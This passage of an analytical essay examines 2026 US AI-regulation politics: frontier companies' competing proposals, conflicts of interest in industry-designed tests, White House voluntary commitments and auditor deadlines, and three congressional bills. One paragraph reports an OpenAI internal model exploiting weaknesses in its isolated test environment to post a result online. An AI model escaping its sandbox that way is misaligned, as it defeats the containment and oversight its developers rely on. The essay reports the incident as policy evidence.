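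Her other objection is harder to answer. Whoever designs the tests decides in practice what counts as dangerous, and OpenAI wanted CAISI to develop its measures of self-improving AI with the developers, using data they supplied. Hassabis also wanted to begin with tests designed in consultation with the companies, though the body he proposed would later write its own secret tests. Under both plans, the firms being tested would have a lot of influence over the standard while the regulator was new and short of expertise.

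FINRA's own record gives reason for caution. FINRA has the power to label risky brokerages "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, according to an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting that Kahn cites. The consultants found at least 13 that should have had the label. A former FINRA enforcement chief has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. SLCG has an interest in finding fault because it advises law firms that handle securities disputes, but letting an industry pay its own regulator does create a conflict of interest.

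Anthropic suggested addressing that conflict by paying outside evaluators from a common fund and assigning the best-rated ones to developers at random, so that a company couldn't choose a lenient one. Khan suggested having the government do the tests, because the United States has only about five frontier developers.

OpenAI's plan to base a federal law on existing state laws raises a related worry, that the law would require little change from the leading companies. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed and that the ones that became law resemble what the industry already does. However, OpenAI also proposed adding compulsory tests and audits.

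OpenAI had also faced the opposite suspicion in April, when critics called its policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism" (Goldman, 2026, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*). Both suspicions could be right if the company wanted rules that were hard for newcomers and easy for itself.

### From August to December

The White House continued its voluntary approach. By 3 August it was inviting companies to review a new safety framework, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026). At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" after a meeting with President Trump. The commitment centres on independent audits and stronger internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

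No law enforces a "morally binding" accord, but unlike the 2023 pledges, this one soon had deadlines. On 3 December, officials and company leaders agreed on dates for four goals of the accord, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls "nonbinding". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies were to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and had January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

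In Congress, the argument was at first mostly about preemption. On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Six days later, Anthropic told Congress not to block state laws unless it passed a "rigorous" federal one, and even then it wanted any preemption to be narrow (Rozen, *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, 2026). OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argued for a single national regime centred on federal testing.

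Lawmakers then moved towards stricter rules. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would make NSA access to frontier models mandatory, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. By mid-September, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and federal power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

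*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were before Congress in early December. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would preempt stronger state laws.

- **The FRONTIER Act**, Trahan's revised bill, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
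- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, also uses independent organisations, but requires approval before a company can release an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve. Most of it would take effect only after 18 months.

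The companies' published terms suggest what they would object to in the bills. Anthropic had asked for independent evaluators and a government power to block, and all three bills contain some version of both or a government substitute. OpenAI could support FRONTIER's outside checks, but all three bills would give the government the veto that OpenAI opposed in June.

### What the sequence separates

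The events of 2026 count most clearly against the defender's claim that Altman had always wanted licences for dangerous future models and was only waiting for such models to arrive. In 2023 his example of a dangerous ability was a model that could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Kahn reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an internal model had spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its isolated test environment to post a result on the internet. The model did not copy itself, but its behaviour was close to the danger Altman had described, and OpenAI was also reporting early signs of self-improving AI. The company added new safeguards in response and continued to oppose a government veto.

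A defender could reply that Altman meant an even higher threshold, though he never defined one exactly. The critics' explanation fits better, but it has to account for OpenAI's support for mandatory tests, annual audits and liability, none of which the company had offered in 2025.

Amodei's essay is some evidence against a purely political explanation. Eight days after the president signed an order that disclaimed any government power to block releases, Amodei asked for that power. Axios judged that his ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering. A leader who asked only for what officials would accept would have stopped at compulsory testing, as OpenAI did. Politics may still have affected his timing, since he said policymakers had become easier to persuade.

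Anthropic's share offering makes the request harder to explain by profit. The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that the company had filed for the offering only about nine days earlier. Investors would rather avoid a rule that could halt the company's best product, so the request comes close to the kind that would count most against the commercial theory. The evidence is weaker because the rule had little chance of passing at the time, so asking for it carried less risk, and because it would also have bound Anthropic's main American rivals. But Amodei said that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its proposals, which suggests the request did carry some risk.

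Both companies were expected to sell shares in 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic says government should be able to halt catastrophic AI deployments*. They disagreed about the veto, so the expected sales cannot by themselves explain either position.

The Commerce Department's directive gave companies a business reason to welcome Hassabis's plan. Before 12 June, a formal review looked like an extra delay. Afterwards, the alternative was an order that could arrive overnight without any published test, so a review with a 30-day limit could seem like a relief. The directive can't explain what OpenAI and Amodei had already published, and Hassabis had been preparing his plan for months.

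The explanations are almost impossible to tell apart in Hassabis's case, because his plan suited both the danger and the officials. He had wanted strong international oversight since 2023, so part of the plan was not new. He cited the cyber risks, but he also briefed the administration before publishing and got what he called very positive noises in response. The plan's first stage was voluntary and lasted up to 30 days, like the review in the president's order. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture the year before and had since left his White House post, thought the idea had merit.

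Zuckerberg saw the same evidence and dealt with the same government, yet his memo argued for wider access. That fits both Meta's stake in open models and a sincere belief in them. Meta signed the president's commitment in September, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, so the signature does not distinguish Meta from the others.

The test of 2026 is hard to interpret, mainly because the causes were not independent. Mythos Preview alarmed both officials and company leaders, and the officials' reaction then changed how much a rule would burden companies. A leader who followed Washington in 2026 was therefore also responding indirectly to the evidence of danger. A cleaner test would be a visible danger that officials did not react to, or a change of officials without any new danger. Trump's election was closer to the second case, and OpenAI asked for lighter regulation after it.

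The MONITOR Act may provide another test, because its approval requirement is close to what Altman asked the Senate for in 2023.
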